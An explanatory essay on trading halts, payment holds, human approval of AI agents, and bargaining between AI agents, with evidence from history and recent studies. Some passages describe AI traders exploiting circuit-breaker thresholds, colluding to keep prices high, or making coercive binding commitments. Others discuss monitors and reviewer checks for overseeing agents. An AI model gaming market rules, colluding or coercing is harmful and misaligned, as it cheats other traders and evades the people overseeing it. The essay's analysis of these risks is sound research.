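American exchanges had already made the mistake of setting their halt thresholds too close together. On 27 October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% triggered a 30-minute halt. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the fall had passed 7%, which closed the market for the day. The Working Group reports a consensus that the close thresholds and the prospect of early closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the thresholds substantially.

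### Selling before the halt

The prospect of a trading halt can cause the selling that the halt is meant to interrupt. Suppose an investor has to raise cash by noon. She can sell a share now for 93.50 or wait for an expected price of 94. If trading halts before she sells, she misses her deadline and has 88 left after the penalty. Compared with selling now, waiting gains her 0.50 if she can still trade and loses her 5.50 if she can't, so she should sell immediately if the chance of a halt is above one in twelve. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

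*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically. In the model, investors dislike holding shares through a halt because they cannot adjust to news while trading is stopped. As the market nears the threshold, some sell, and the price falls until others are willing to buy. Volatility rises, further falls become more likely, and the chance of a halt grows faster and faster.

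The study then tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the study measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment, so the test did not depend on the few actual halts. As this distance shrank, volatility, trading volume and the risk of sharp falls all rose, as the model predicts. However, news bad enough to bring the market close to a 7% fall would probably have made trading heavier and prices more volatile even without a halt rule.

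The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect in March 2020. It noted that prices kept falling after the 7% halts but stopped short of 13%, which suggests that they settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. This is a weak test, because the theory concerns the minutes before a halt. On 16 March the market crossed the 7% threshold one second after opening, which left no time for a rush to sell.

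Researchers also disagree about the effects of China's market-wide circuit breakers. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of single-share price ceilings, known as the magnet effect, grew as much as sixfold when the index neared its own threshold, but only for a small group of shares. Other work on the same few days found no magnet effect.

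Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's normal range of movement. He also told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as price falls. He saw no obvious signs of disorderly trading in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

South Korea's exchange has recently used its circuit breakers often. On the morning of 28 July, it first restricted only computer-program trading, a measure known as a sidecar, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The main index still fell by more than 8%, triggering a 20-minute halt to all trading. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports another halt the next day, at least the eighth of the year, and Silva's *How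 Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes one on 15 October. Investors were reacting to oil prices, interest rates and doubts about spending on AI. Slowing the programs did not remove those reasons to sell, and 20 minutes was too short to resolve any of them.

### Delays too short to notice

Some exchanges impose much shorter delays, known as speed bumps. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which takes 350 millionths of a second. During that time, the exchange can update the prices of certain waiting orders so that a faster trader cannot exploit a price that has just become outdated.

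Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed races for speed between traders on exchanges handling orders one at a time. When news makes a dealer's offer out of date, the dealer tries to cancel it while other fast traders try to accept it. A dealer with nine equally fast rivals gets there first only one time in ten. Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then execute them together at one price. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than a rival would benefit only if the news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which would happen one time in a thousand.

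Batch auctions would protect dealers and reduce wasteful spending on speed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) adds that they could make it harder for AI traders to collude, because they obscure who stopped colluding and delay retaliation. Quick retaliation helped students cooperate in the laboratory, but it can also help traders keep prices artificially high.

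Batch auctions do not stop a panic, however. With ten auctions a second, people who want to sell within the next minute have 600 chances to do so, and the price can fall at each one. Even the five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash lasted as long as fifty of these auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange was still matching orders in batches every five seconds in March 2020, and its main index fell by nearly 6% on the 19th of that month.

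### Holding a customer's money

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to contact the customer and the police, and it affects few honest payments. A bank could apply a similar hold to large transfers during a run. If it also treated all requests made during the hold as simultaneous, as in a batch auction, a fast AI agent would gain nothing by submitting its request first.

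Customers would still have a reason to withdraw, and the threat of a hold could make them do it sooner. American money market funds, which many companies use like bank accounts, had this problem. Under rules adopted in 2014, certain funds could charge for withdrawals or block them if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew fastest from funds that were approaching that limit. The SEC removed the link between the limit and these restrictions in 2023.

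Holds also harm customers who need their money. At Silicon Valley Bank, a 72-hour hold on large withdrawals might have lasted until the authorities announced a rescue. But many of the bank's customers were start-ups with staff to pay, and a company that misses payroll is harmed even if its deposit turns out to be safe.

Another option is to require the customer's consent for each transfer a banking agent proposes. European payment rules already require many online payments to carry a code tied to the exact amount and recipient, so a thief cannot reuse an approval for a different payment. A similar check on agents would restore a good deal of delay. If an agent detects a rumour at 3 a.m., most customers won't approve a transfer until they wake up.

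However, the request itself could spread the panic, because a message asking customers to approve an emergency transfer would alert even those who would not otherwise have heard the rumour. Customers who find the requests annoying would also look for an agent or bank that accepts one standing permission, which removes the delay.

### Approval by a person

Companies often propose human approval as a general safeguard for AI agents. It could restore hesitation and discretion as well as delay, but only if the person approving has time to think and some basis for saying no.

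Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to check a request properly. In an eight-hour day she can check 480. If the agents send 2,000, she would have about 14 seconds for each to get through them all, so she must either let a backlog build up or stop checking properly. Adding reviewers reduces the number of requests each one handles, but that number rises again if the company adds more agents.

Reviewers can fall into the habit of approving everything even when requests come at a manageable pace. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who does this is right 99.9% of the time and comes to see checking as pointless. Hospitals have seen something similar with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the overrides were justified because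 the software raised too many trivial warnings, but people who see so many trivial warnings also learn to ignore the important ones.

La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, discuss ways to make people think before they accept a computer's advice, such as making them wait some seconds to see it. They warn that forced waiting can be counterproductive when time is short, for example in a clinic, and that people may get used to it. They also doubt that methods tested on one person with one AI system will work in large organisations. Airport security uses a more active method, in which software occasionally inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag. This keeps staff alert and reveals who has stopped looking. Companies could similarly plant harmful requests among those their reviewers see.

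Brunnermeier suggests requiring approval only above certain thresholds. If these are too high, AI agents act unchecked when it matters most, and if they are too low, reviewers start approving automatically. He also notes that if nobody can explain why an AI agent wants to make a trade, the person who approves it takes on legal responsibility without gaining any real control, and more time would not solve this problem.

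### A year's wait before war

In 1913 and 1914 William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, signed treaties with thirty countries to give governments time to calm down. Most of the treaties came into force. Under a typical treaty, if diplomacy failed, the two sides would send their dispute to a five-person commission with at most two members from the countries involved. The commission had a year to investigate, and neither side could go to war until it reported, though both were free to reject its findings.

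The commission would use the wait to establish the facts. But the treaties bound only the countries that signed them. Britain and France signed in September 1914, when they were already at war with Germany and had good reason to stay on good terms with the United States. Germany approved of the idea but never signed. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan wanted to handle the dispute in the spirit of his treaties. President Wilson took a harder line, and Bryan resigned. The United States did not enter the war until April 1917, almost two years after the sinking, although no treaty required it to wait.

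No Bryan commission ever clearly prevented a war. The best-known use of a Bryan treaty came in the early 1990s, when the United States and Chile settled compensation for a 1976 political assassination in Washington. The treaties may have discouraged some disputes from escalating, but most of the countries that signed were unlikely to fight the United States anyway.

A government can also use a waiting period to prepare an attack. Bryan had wanted to stop both sides from building up their forces during the investigation, but most of the treaties left this out. The League of Nations later adopted its own waiting period, which barred members from going to war until three months after an arbitrators' award or a report by its Council. Italy used the ten months after a border clash with Ethiopia in December 1934 to ship an army to East Africa, then invaded. Other governments had the same ten months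 to act, but they did not use them to stop Mussolini.

### Brunnermeier and Rajan on AI traders

A halt is most useful if people can work out what went wrong before trading resumes. In a paper presented at the Jackson Hole central banking symposium in August 2026, Brunnermeier considers a future in which they cannot, because people are unable to interpret how AI agents decide even though the agents can predict how people will respond. He calls this "asymmetric understanding." He presents it as a bad case worth preparing for, but thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

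He accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, partly by letting slower traders come in as buyers. But AI traders could learn to exploit the rule, perhaps by pushing prices over the threshold to trap rivals or by positioning themselves to profit from the reopening auction.

A kill switch that shut down AI traders could be even worse. A fund that owns shares often sells futures to protect itself against a fall, and a sudden shutdown could leave it with only one of the two positions. Lenders would demand more collateral from such firms just as the programs that normally trade disappeared. Once a market depends on those programs, human traders cannot replace them at short notice. Brunnermeier therefore calls circuit breakers and kill switches partly an illusion.

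His alternative is to divide markets in advance, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, regulators could switch it off and move essential trading to the slow one, where people would have kept up their trading skills. The split would disadvantage investors in ordinary times, because each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market.

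It is unclear how well the division would hold. Traders in the slow venue would still see prices in the fast one, so a crash could spread between them, as one did from futures to shares in 2010. Investors might also move to whichever venue offered better prices, leaving the fallback too small to use.

In his reply at the symposium, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan asks whether people are any easier to explain or to align with their employers' goals than AI is. To manage people nobody fully understands, finance already requires capital and collateral, makes them share in losses, and limits their size and borrowing. With these safeguards, nobody needs to react in the middle of a crisis, though demands for more collateral can force firms to sell when prices are already falling.

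Rajan suspects that the greatest danger is AI traders all doing the same thing, as the funds that followed selling formulas did in 1987. To see how likely this is, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and they produced quite different verses. This proves little, since programs with different writing styles can still all decide to sell. He also asks whether AI might stay calm and buy when people panic. The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) offers a little evidence that it might. In it, Paul Kedrosky describes testing language models on seven disguised financial crises. The models generally underreacted to the crises and overreacted to trivial events.

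Rajan concludes that policy changes need more experience and debate. That is reasonable for a costly, hard-to-reverse reform like dividing markets, but it is a weaker reason to delay testing how AI traders behave around a halt, which researchers can do in a simulation.

### What makes a delay work

The effect of a delay depends heavily on who is subject to it, as the American bank holiday of 1933 shows. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to stop a run. People and companies there drew on accounts in other states instead, and depositors elsewhere withdrew money in case their own governors did the same. By early March most states had closed or restricted their banks.

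On 6 March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, so depositors could no longer avoid the delay by going elsewhere. Congress passed an emergency law three days later, and officials began deciding which banks were sound enough to reopen. Banks began reopening on 13 March, and within two weeks customers had brought back more than half of the cash they had hoarded. The pause was not the only reason, because the law also let the Federal Reserve supply the reopened banks with almost unlimited currency. But officials needed the time to arrange that support and inspect the banks. The drawback was that people across the country could barely use their savings for a week.

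Small gaps in the coverage of a trading halt matter more when traders are fast. In March 2020, the exchange that trades S&P 500 futures stopped its market by hand, about a minute after each halt in shares began. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts in the four gaps. These trades did little harm, but an AI agent can do a lot in a minute.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market in which a fake headline prompts trading agents built on language models to sell, and tests a safeguard that covers only some of them. Unlike in the race model, one exempt agent does not defeat the safeguard, because a market can absorb a few sellers. But when the safeguard missed a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs. When it missed half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

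A safeguard's effect also depends on what triggers it. Another safeguard stopped each agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. This kept the agents from making an outside price shock worse, but the fake headline still caused a crash in 6% of runs with 400 agents, because they sold before any of them had lost money. A more sensitive trigger based on price movements halted trading unnecessarily an average of 2.4 times in a calm hour with 400 agents built on Gemini, compared with 1.5 times at a less sensitive setting.

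*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for AI agents in general, not just traders. Monitors would watch for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The response could start with higher fees or a limit on how often certain agents may act, and go as far as a pause on all non-essential activity. Each halt would automatically trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume only after somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A pause that lasts until this work is done avoids the weakness of a fixed 15-minute halt, but a long investigation could be very expensive.

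The proposal assumes an enclosed system whose operator can stop every agent, but many agents will operate outside such systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them all. A company can pause its own agents and an exchange can pause its members, but a shared delay on the open internet would require an agreement between the agents' principals.

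## What bargaining between AI agents could replace

Where no authority can impose a pause, the parties can still agree to one. People rarely manage this in a panic, because thousands of strangers can't find each other, settle terms and sign in time. AI agents might be fast enough to do it, and the agreed pause could then substitute for the human friction that their speed removes.

### Coase's idea and the AI version

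Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of damage a day to a nearby laundry, and a filter would cost $30 a day. If the law makes the factory pay for the damage, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can pay it $40 a day to install one, and both are better off. The factory installs the filter either way, provided that bargaining costs little. This reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase and is now known as the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) points out that Coase did not set out to offer a theorem. He used the fiction of costless bargaining to help expose faults in an older theory.

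To bargain, people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. One factory and one laundry can do this, but 10,000 residents usually can't. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could do it for them. He imagines an agent for a family whose child has asthma. It charges diesel trucks for entering the street, and each truck's agent either pays or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the price drops to zero. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a joint price.

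Much of the cost of using a market comes from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do all of this very cheaply, which might make this kind of bargaining affordable.

A bank run fits Coase's pattern because each withdrawal harms the other depositors. In the earlier two-depositor example, a depositor who withdraws while the other waits loses 10 and costs the other 70. Together they receive 220 if both wait and 140 otherwise, so an agreement for both to wait is worth 80.

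To replace friction, the agreement has to reach everyone who could start the run, be complete before anyone acts, and be believable. The race model shows how demanding the time limit is. If ten agents each act after one second on average, and an agreement takes a hundredth of a second on average, the agreement comes first 91% of the time. With a thousand agents it comes first only 9% of the time, even if a thousand can agree as quickly as ten. (Krier's nanosecond is a figure of speech, since light travels only about 30 centimetres in that time.)

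Agents can avoid the race by negotiating in advance. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half early. Depositors' agents could likewise agree, before there is any sign of trouble, that everyone who has signed will wait 48 hours before withdrawing if withdrawals pass a certain level. Agreeing early also avoids the alarm that a sudden request for a standstill would cause.

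### A standstill among depositors

The table shows what one depositor receives under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the other waits: wait / withdraw | If the other withdraws: wait / withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Original assurance game | 110 / 100 | 40 / 70 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 110 / 120 | 40 / 70 |
| Assurance game, with a guarantee of 70 for anyone who waits | 110 / 100 | 70 / 70 |
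| Assurance game, where a lone withdrawer pays the other 30 | 110 / 70 | 70 / 70 |

In the original game, a depositor who is sure the other will keep to a standstill does best by keeping to it herself, so nobody has to enforce it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would sign the agreement and then withdraw. A penalty of more than 10 for breaking it would make waiting the better choice if the other depositor waits. A penalty of more than 30 would make waiting better whatever the other does.

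Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the same distinction about states. He describes two gunslingers who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. But Fearon thinks the two sides could easily solve the problem by talking if each wanted to attack only when it expected the other to attack.

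Promising to wait may not be enough. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises in some assurance games carry no information. A depositor who plans to withdraw still wants the other to wait, because she then gets 100 instead of 70, so she would promise to wait whatever she intended. Promises can still help by drawing both parties' attention to the same outcome. In experiments that Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1992, most pairs reached the better outcome when both players could announce their plans first. But each depositor has to be more than 75% sure that the other will wait, and an agent instructed to minimise losses might want to be much surer.

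People have sometimes arranged standstills during a panic. In December 1997 foreign banks were refusing to renew short-term loans to South Korean banks, and none of them wanted to be the last to get its money out. Over Christmas, American, European and Japanese officials persuaded the largest lenders to keep their loans in place. In early 1998 the lenders exchanged more than $20 billion of these loans for longer ones guaranteed by the Korean government. The lenders were few and under pressure from their own governments, which made them much easier to organise than a crowd of anonymous depositors.

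Under Coase's approach, a depositor who withdraws alone would have to pay the other depositor 30. Waiting is then never the worse choice, and neither depositor needs to trust the other. The bank could deduct the payment from the withdrawal. In 2023 American regulators adopted a similar rule for certain money market funds, which must charge investors a fee when too many leave on the same day. The drawback is that a company withdrawing money for payroll pays the same charge as one that is panicking.

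Deposit insurance gets a similar result without an agreement. If the government guarantees 70 to anyone who waits, waiting is never the worse choice. Even a guarantee of 60 would reduce the confidence each depositor needs in the other from 75% to 50%. Insurance also covers people who have no agent and have never heard the rumour. In this example it costs nothing if depositors believe in it, because nobody runs. But it can encourage real banks to take more risk, which is one reason governments limit it. A standstill would be most useful for deposits above the limit, which made up most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank.

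### When someone is missing

With two depositors, one missing signature is enough to ruin the agreement. If one depositor doesn't sign and withdraws, the one who signed and left her money in gets 40 instead of 70. At a larger bank, the agreement can work even if some depositors don't sign. Silicon Valley Bank had enough ready cash to repay 7.5% of its deposits, so it could have paid everyone else under a standstill covering 95% of the money, but not under one covering 90%.

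A careful agent would also want an exit clause, such as one that releases all signatories if withdrawals reach 5% of deposits. That makes signing safer, but outsiders who hold 5% of deposits could release all the signatories at once by withdrawing. As withdrawals approached 5%, agents outside the agreement would have a reason to withdraw quickly, much as investors may sell before a trading halt.

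Some people may stay out on purpose. Krier discusses a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, which tempts each owner to demand an absurdly high price. He proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines the figures into one offer that the developer can take or leave. Krier argues that owners gain nothing by exaggerating because they all receive the same price.

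This works less well if every owner keeps the right to refuse. Suppose 100 owners have minimum prices spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, which add up to about 5 million. Paying everyone enough to satisfy the most reluctant owner would cost almost 10 million if all payments are equal, and that owner can raise the total by exaggerating. A developer willing to pay 7 million would give up, although the project is worth more to him than the owners need in compensation. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but would also tax owners who honestly report a high price.

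George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, if a project needs everyone's consent and nobody knows how much the others value it, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows. Easier communication doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. A standstill is more promising when it can succeed without a few of the parties, or when everyone already wants the same outcome and nobody needs compensation.

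A coalition that can form quickly enough to stop a panic could also fix prices. An agreement among investors not to sell below a certain price might prevent a crash or cheat buyers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* treats collusion as one of the main ways a market run by agents can fail, and proposes supervising these markets through legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight.

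### Secrets that speed does not uncover

Some parties will hold back only if somebody pays them. A company that needs cash for wages might leave its deposit in place for a fee, but only the company knows how badly it needs the money, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The other depositors have a reason to understate how much they would benefit if it waited.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple version of this problem, in which one person might sell an object to another. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own figure. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

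Bidding honestly is not the best strategy in this game. A buyer who offers slightly less than her true value loses a few deals but pays less in all the others. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with cost *C* asks for 2*C*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *V* offers 2*V*/3 + 1/12. If the object costs the seller 0.4 and is worth 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both. In this equilibrium, they trade only when *V* exceeds *C* by at least 1/4.

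*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) gives the resulting losses. The buyer and seller trade 28% of the time, although trade would be worthwhile 50% of the time. Their average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that perfect bargaining would achieve. The share is that high because the deals they miss are the less valuable ones.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no other procedure could do better in this example. Its general theorem is that no bargaining procedure can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, provided that the two valuations are independent, secret and drawn from overlapping ranges, either party can walk away, and no outsider adds money.

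The proof covers every possible procedure, including one with a million rounds in a second, because under any rules a mediator could get the same result by asking both parties for their true values and playing their strategies for them. The mediator has to leave each party a large enough share of the gain to make honesty worthwhile, but for every beneficial trade to happen, the two shares would have to add up to more than the trade creates. In the example, an outsider would have to contribute an average of 1/6, as much as perfect bargaining would create in total, to recover the missing 16%.

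AI agents could reach the 84% sooner, but speed alone would not get them beyond it. The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) also shows that fully efficient trade is possible when people want the object more as they become richer, provided their preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

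Mistaken beliefs can matter too. Crawford considers traders who predict each other incorrectly. The last column of the table follows from the gaps he gives.

| What each trader assumes about the other | Gap needed for a trade | How often they trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other names a random price | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| The other behaves as in the equilibrium above | 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
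| The other expects a random price | 1/6 | 35% | 93% |

Traders in the last row beat the theorem's limit because each overestimates how hard the other will bargain and so makes a better offer than necessary. Developers could perhaps build agents that make similarly generous offers. But an owner would then profit from sending a tougher agent against them, and agents that learned from experience might stop overestimating their opponents.

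### Bargains that could prevent a war

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Country A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can therefore expect 50 from a war, and B 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Fearon offers three explanations for why governments do not always find such a division.

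One reason bargaining can fail to prevent war is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In Fearon's model, an announcement that a government can make without sacrificing anything generally leaves the risk of war unchanged, because the government would say whatever got it the best terms. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". AI agents could have exchanged such warnings much faster, but the speed would not have made the warnings more credible.

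Software might help when a government wants to prove its strength but can't safely reveal its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. A trusted program could take secret information from both sides and reveal only the estimated odds. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without disclosing the data behind it. They can show that a figure follows from a set of records, but not that the records are true.

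Fearon's second explanation is that governments may be unable to commit to an agreement. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it strikes first but a 45% chance if B does. A could then expect 65 from attacking first, and B could expect 45. No division of 100 gives both sides that much, so at least one side would be tempted to break any agreement. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often that large, or that they were in 1914, but smaller ones still leave less room for a deal.

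A declining country may attack a growing rival because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and the rival cannot commit to being generous once it is stronger. AI agents could draft a treaty in a second but could not make a future government respect it. Krier's plan relies on courts to make a trucking company pay what its agent promised. No court has that power over two rival states, and he concedes that even within a country, those in power can break their promises.

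The third explanation is that the parties may be unable to divide what they want, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon finds this less convincing because governments can usually offer compensation, take turns or trade one issue for another. AI agents could be very useful here because they could search through thousands of combinations for a package that both sides prefer to war. They therefore seem best suited to the obstacle that Fearon considers least important. Powell (2006) argues that the indivisible cases are really commitment problems. Two countries could draw lots for a city, for example, but the loser might fight for it anyway.

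Krier accepts that bargaining can do little to stop someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, and leaves that task to the state.

### What waiting reveals

Some of the time people spend bargaining is useful, because waiting can show what someone is unwilling to say or unable to prove. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to an eager buyer and 60 to a reluctant one. The seller can't tell them apart, so she asks for 80 now, or 50 from anyone who waits. The reluctant buyer waits, since he would lose money by paying 80. The eager buyer gains 20 by paying now, or 50 by waiting, minus whatever he loses through the delay. He pays now only if the delay would destroy more than 60% of that 50. If he loses a tenth of what remains each week, the wait has to last about nine weeks.

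Anat Admati and Motty Perry analysed this kind of strategic delay in 1987. A buyer's willingness to wait is informative because waiting hurts an eager buyer more. An AI agent can refuse a thousand offers in a second and lose almost nothing, so its refusals reveal almost nothing about its principal. Shahidi and colleagues note that classic bargaining models assume impatience, whereas an agent's main constraint is computing power. The principal may still be in a hurry, so a long wait can still be informative, but faster agents don't shorten the nine weeks it takes.

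Quick offers can speed up agreement, as Coase argued in 1972 about a monopolist selling durable goods. Once eager buyers have paid 80, a seller with low costs would want to cut the price to just under 60 and sell to the reluctant ones. If the cut is only a millisecond away, eager buyers wait for it, so the seller might as well start just below 60, and everyone buys immediately. She never learns who was eager, but no worthwhile deal fails. This works when only the buyer has a secret that matters, but the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit can still apply when both sides do.

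The loss of information could be more serious in an international crisis. A government that endures a blockade for months shows, without fighting, that it can withstand the hardship. If agents conducted the whole confrontation in seconds, no government could show endurance this way. The remaining signals might be those Fearon warns about, such as mobilising troops, which are credible partly because they risk war.

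Actions that become easy can lose their value as signals in ordinary markets too. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers receiving floods of applications because AI makes it easy to write a tailored letter for every job. They expect online platforms to restore some of the friction, for instance by charging for each post. A reader commenting on Krier's essay similarly objects that the effort of overcoming some obstacles shows what people really want.

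Agents could stake money instead of spending time. A depositor's agent might show that it intends to wait by placing a sum with a third party, who keeps the money if the agent withdraws early. But a stake large enough to be convincing from a household might be trivial to a large company.

### Programs that can read each other

Software may be able to make promises in a way that people can't. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. In the depositors' prisoner's dilemma, both could submit the instruction "Wait if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise, withdraw."

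If both depositors submit this program, both wait and receive 110. If one changes her program to withdraw alone and get 120, the other program detects the difference and withdraws too, leaving each with 70, so neither gains by changing her program. This form of cooperation requires no court and no future meetings in which the players could retaliate.

The identical-copy rule is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. Hadfield and Koh mention newer work in which agents instead act on predictions of what the other will do. But they stress how opaque today's AI agents are. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and another agent cannot reliably predict the model's behavior by reading them.

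The inspected program also has to be the one that controls the money. A depositor could show one program and run another, or call the bank and withdraw the money herself. The bank could prevent this by giving the program sole control of her account for a month. But that would amount to a fixed-term deposit, with the bank enforcing the promise.

### The race to commit first

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose two creditors must agree on how to divide 100 or receive nothing. If one reveals a program that will refuse anything below 90, the other does best to accept 10. Each therefore wants to commit first. If both commit to such demands before seeing the other's program, neither gets anything. Daniel Kokotajlo called this danger the commitment races problem in 2019.

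Faster agents can make such a collision more likely. A signal takes about 28 milliseconds to travel between London and New York through optical fibre, so if an agent in each city commits within a millisecond, neither can have heard from the other first. Two people who take an hour to decide have plenty of time to exchange messages. With faster agents, messages would again be slow relative to decisions, as they were in 1812, when the US Senate voted for war without knowing what London had just announced.

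A milder version needs no binding programs. Hadfield and Koh note that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager than they are to reach a deal. An owner's choice of human negotiators is limited, but she could adjust an AI agent's eagerness almost at will. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a "race to the bottom". If both creditors tell their agents to refuse anything below 60, they get nothing, although each would have preferred 50 to nothing.

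One remedy would be to delay every commitment until one second after both sides have received it. That is long enough for many messages to cross the Atlantic, so agents could discover that their demands are incompatible and revise them. They might still refuse to give way, each hoping the other will. The delay would have to bind both sides before bargaining began, because an agent that could skip it would gain by committing first.

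## How AI negotiators have performed

A standstill between AI agents helps only if the agents can agree to it in time and their principals will honor it. Since 2025, researchers have run well over 100,000 negotiations between AI agents, most involving only two agents with little to lose if talks failed. Agents usually reach agreement under those conditions. They do so less reliably when they face a deadline or when one party wants the talks to fail, and a crisis could easily involve both.

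### Deals over everyday goods

In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its staff. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each agent had $100 to spend and a short interview to guide it, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 per deal. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

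*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, which all used the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The best all-round entry reached agreement 81% of the time. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth made more deals but got less out of each one. In the lease and job negotiations they still earned more overall, because they less often ended up with nothing. That is mildly encouraging for a standstill, where having an agreement matters more than its exact terms.

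However, frequent agreement can hide poor bargaining. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language-model agents. Among those that agreed at least 97% of the time, the share of the available gain they secured ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which agreed most often of all, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model also did worse when the other side gave useful hints, so the agents apparently misread the hints.

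*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers ordered Mexican food or hired contractors from agents for 300 businesses. When the software showed each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results reduced customers' gains further. With 100 results instead of three, gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

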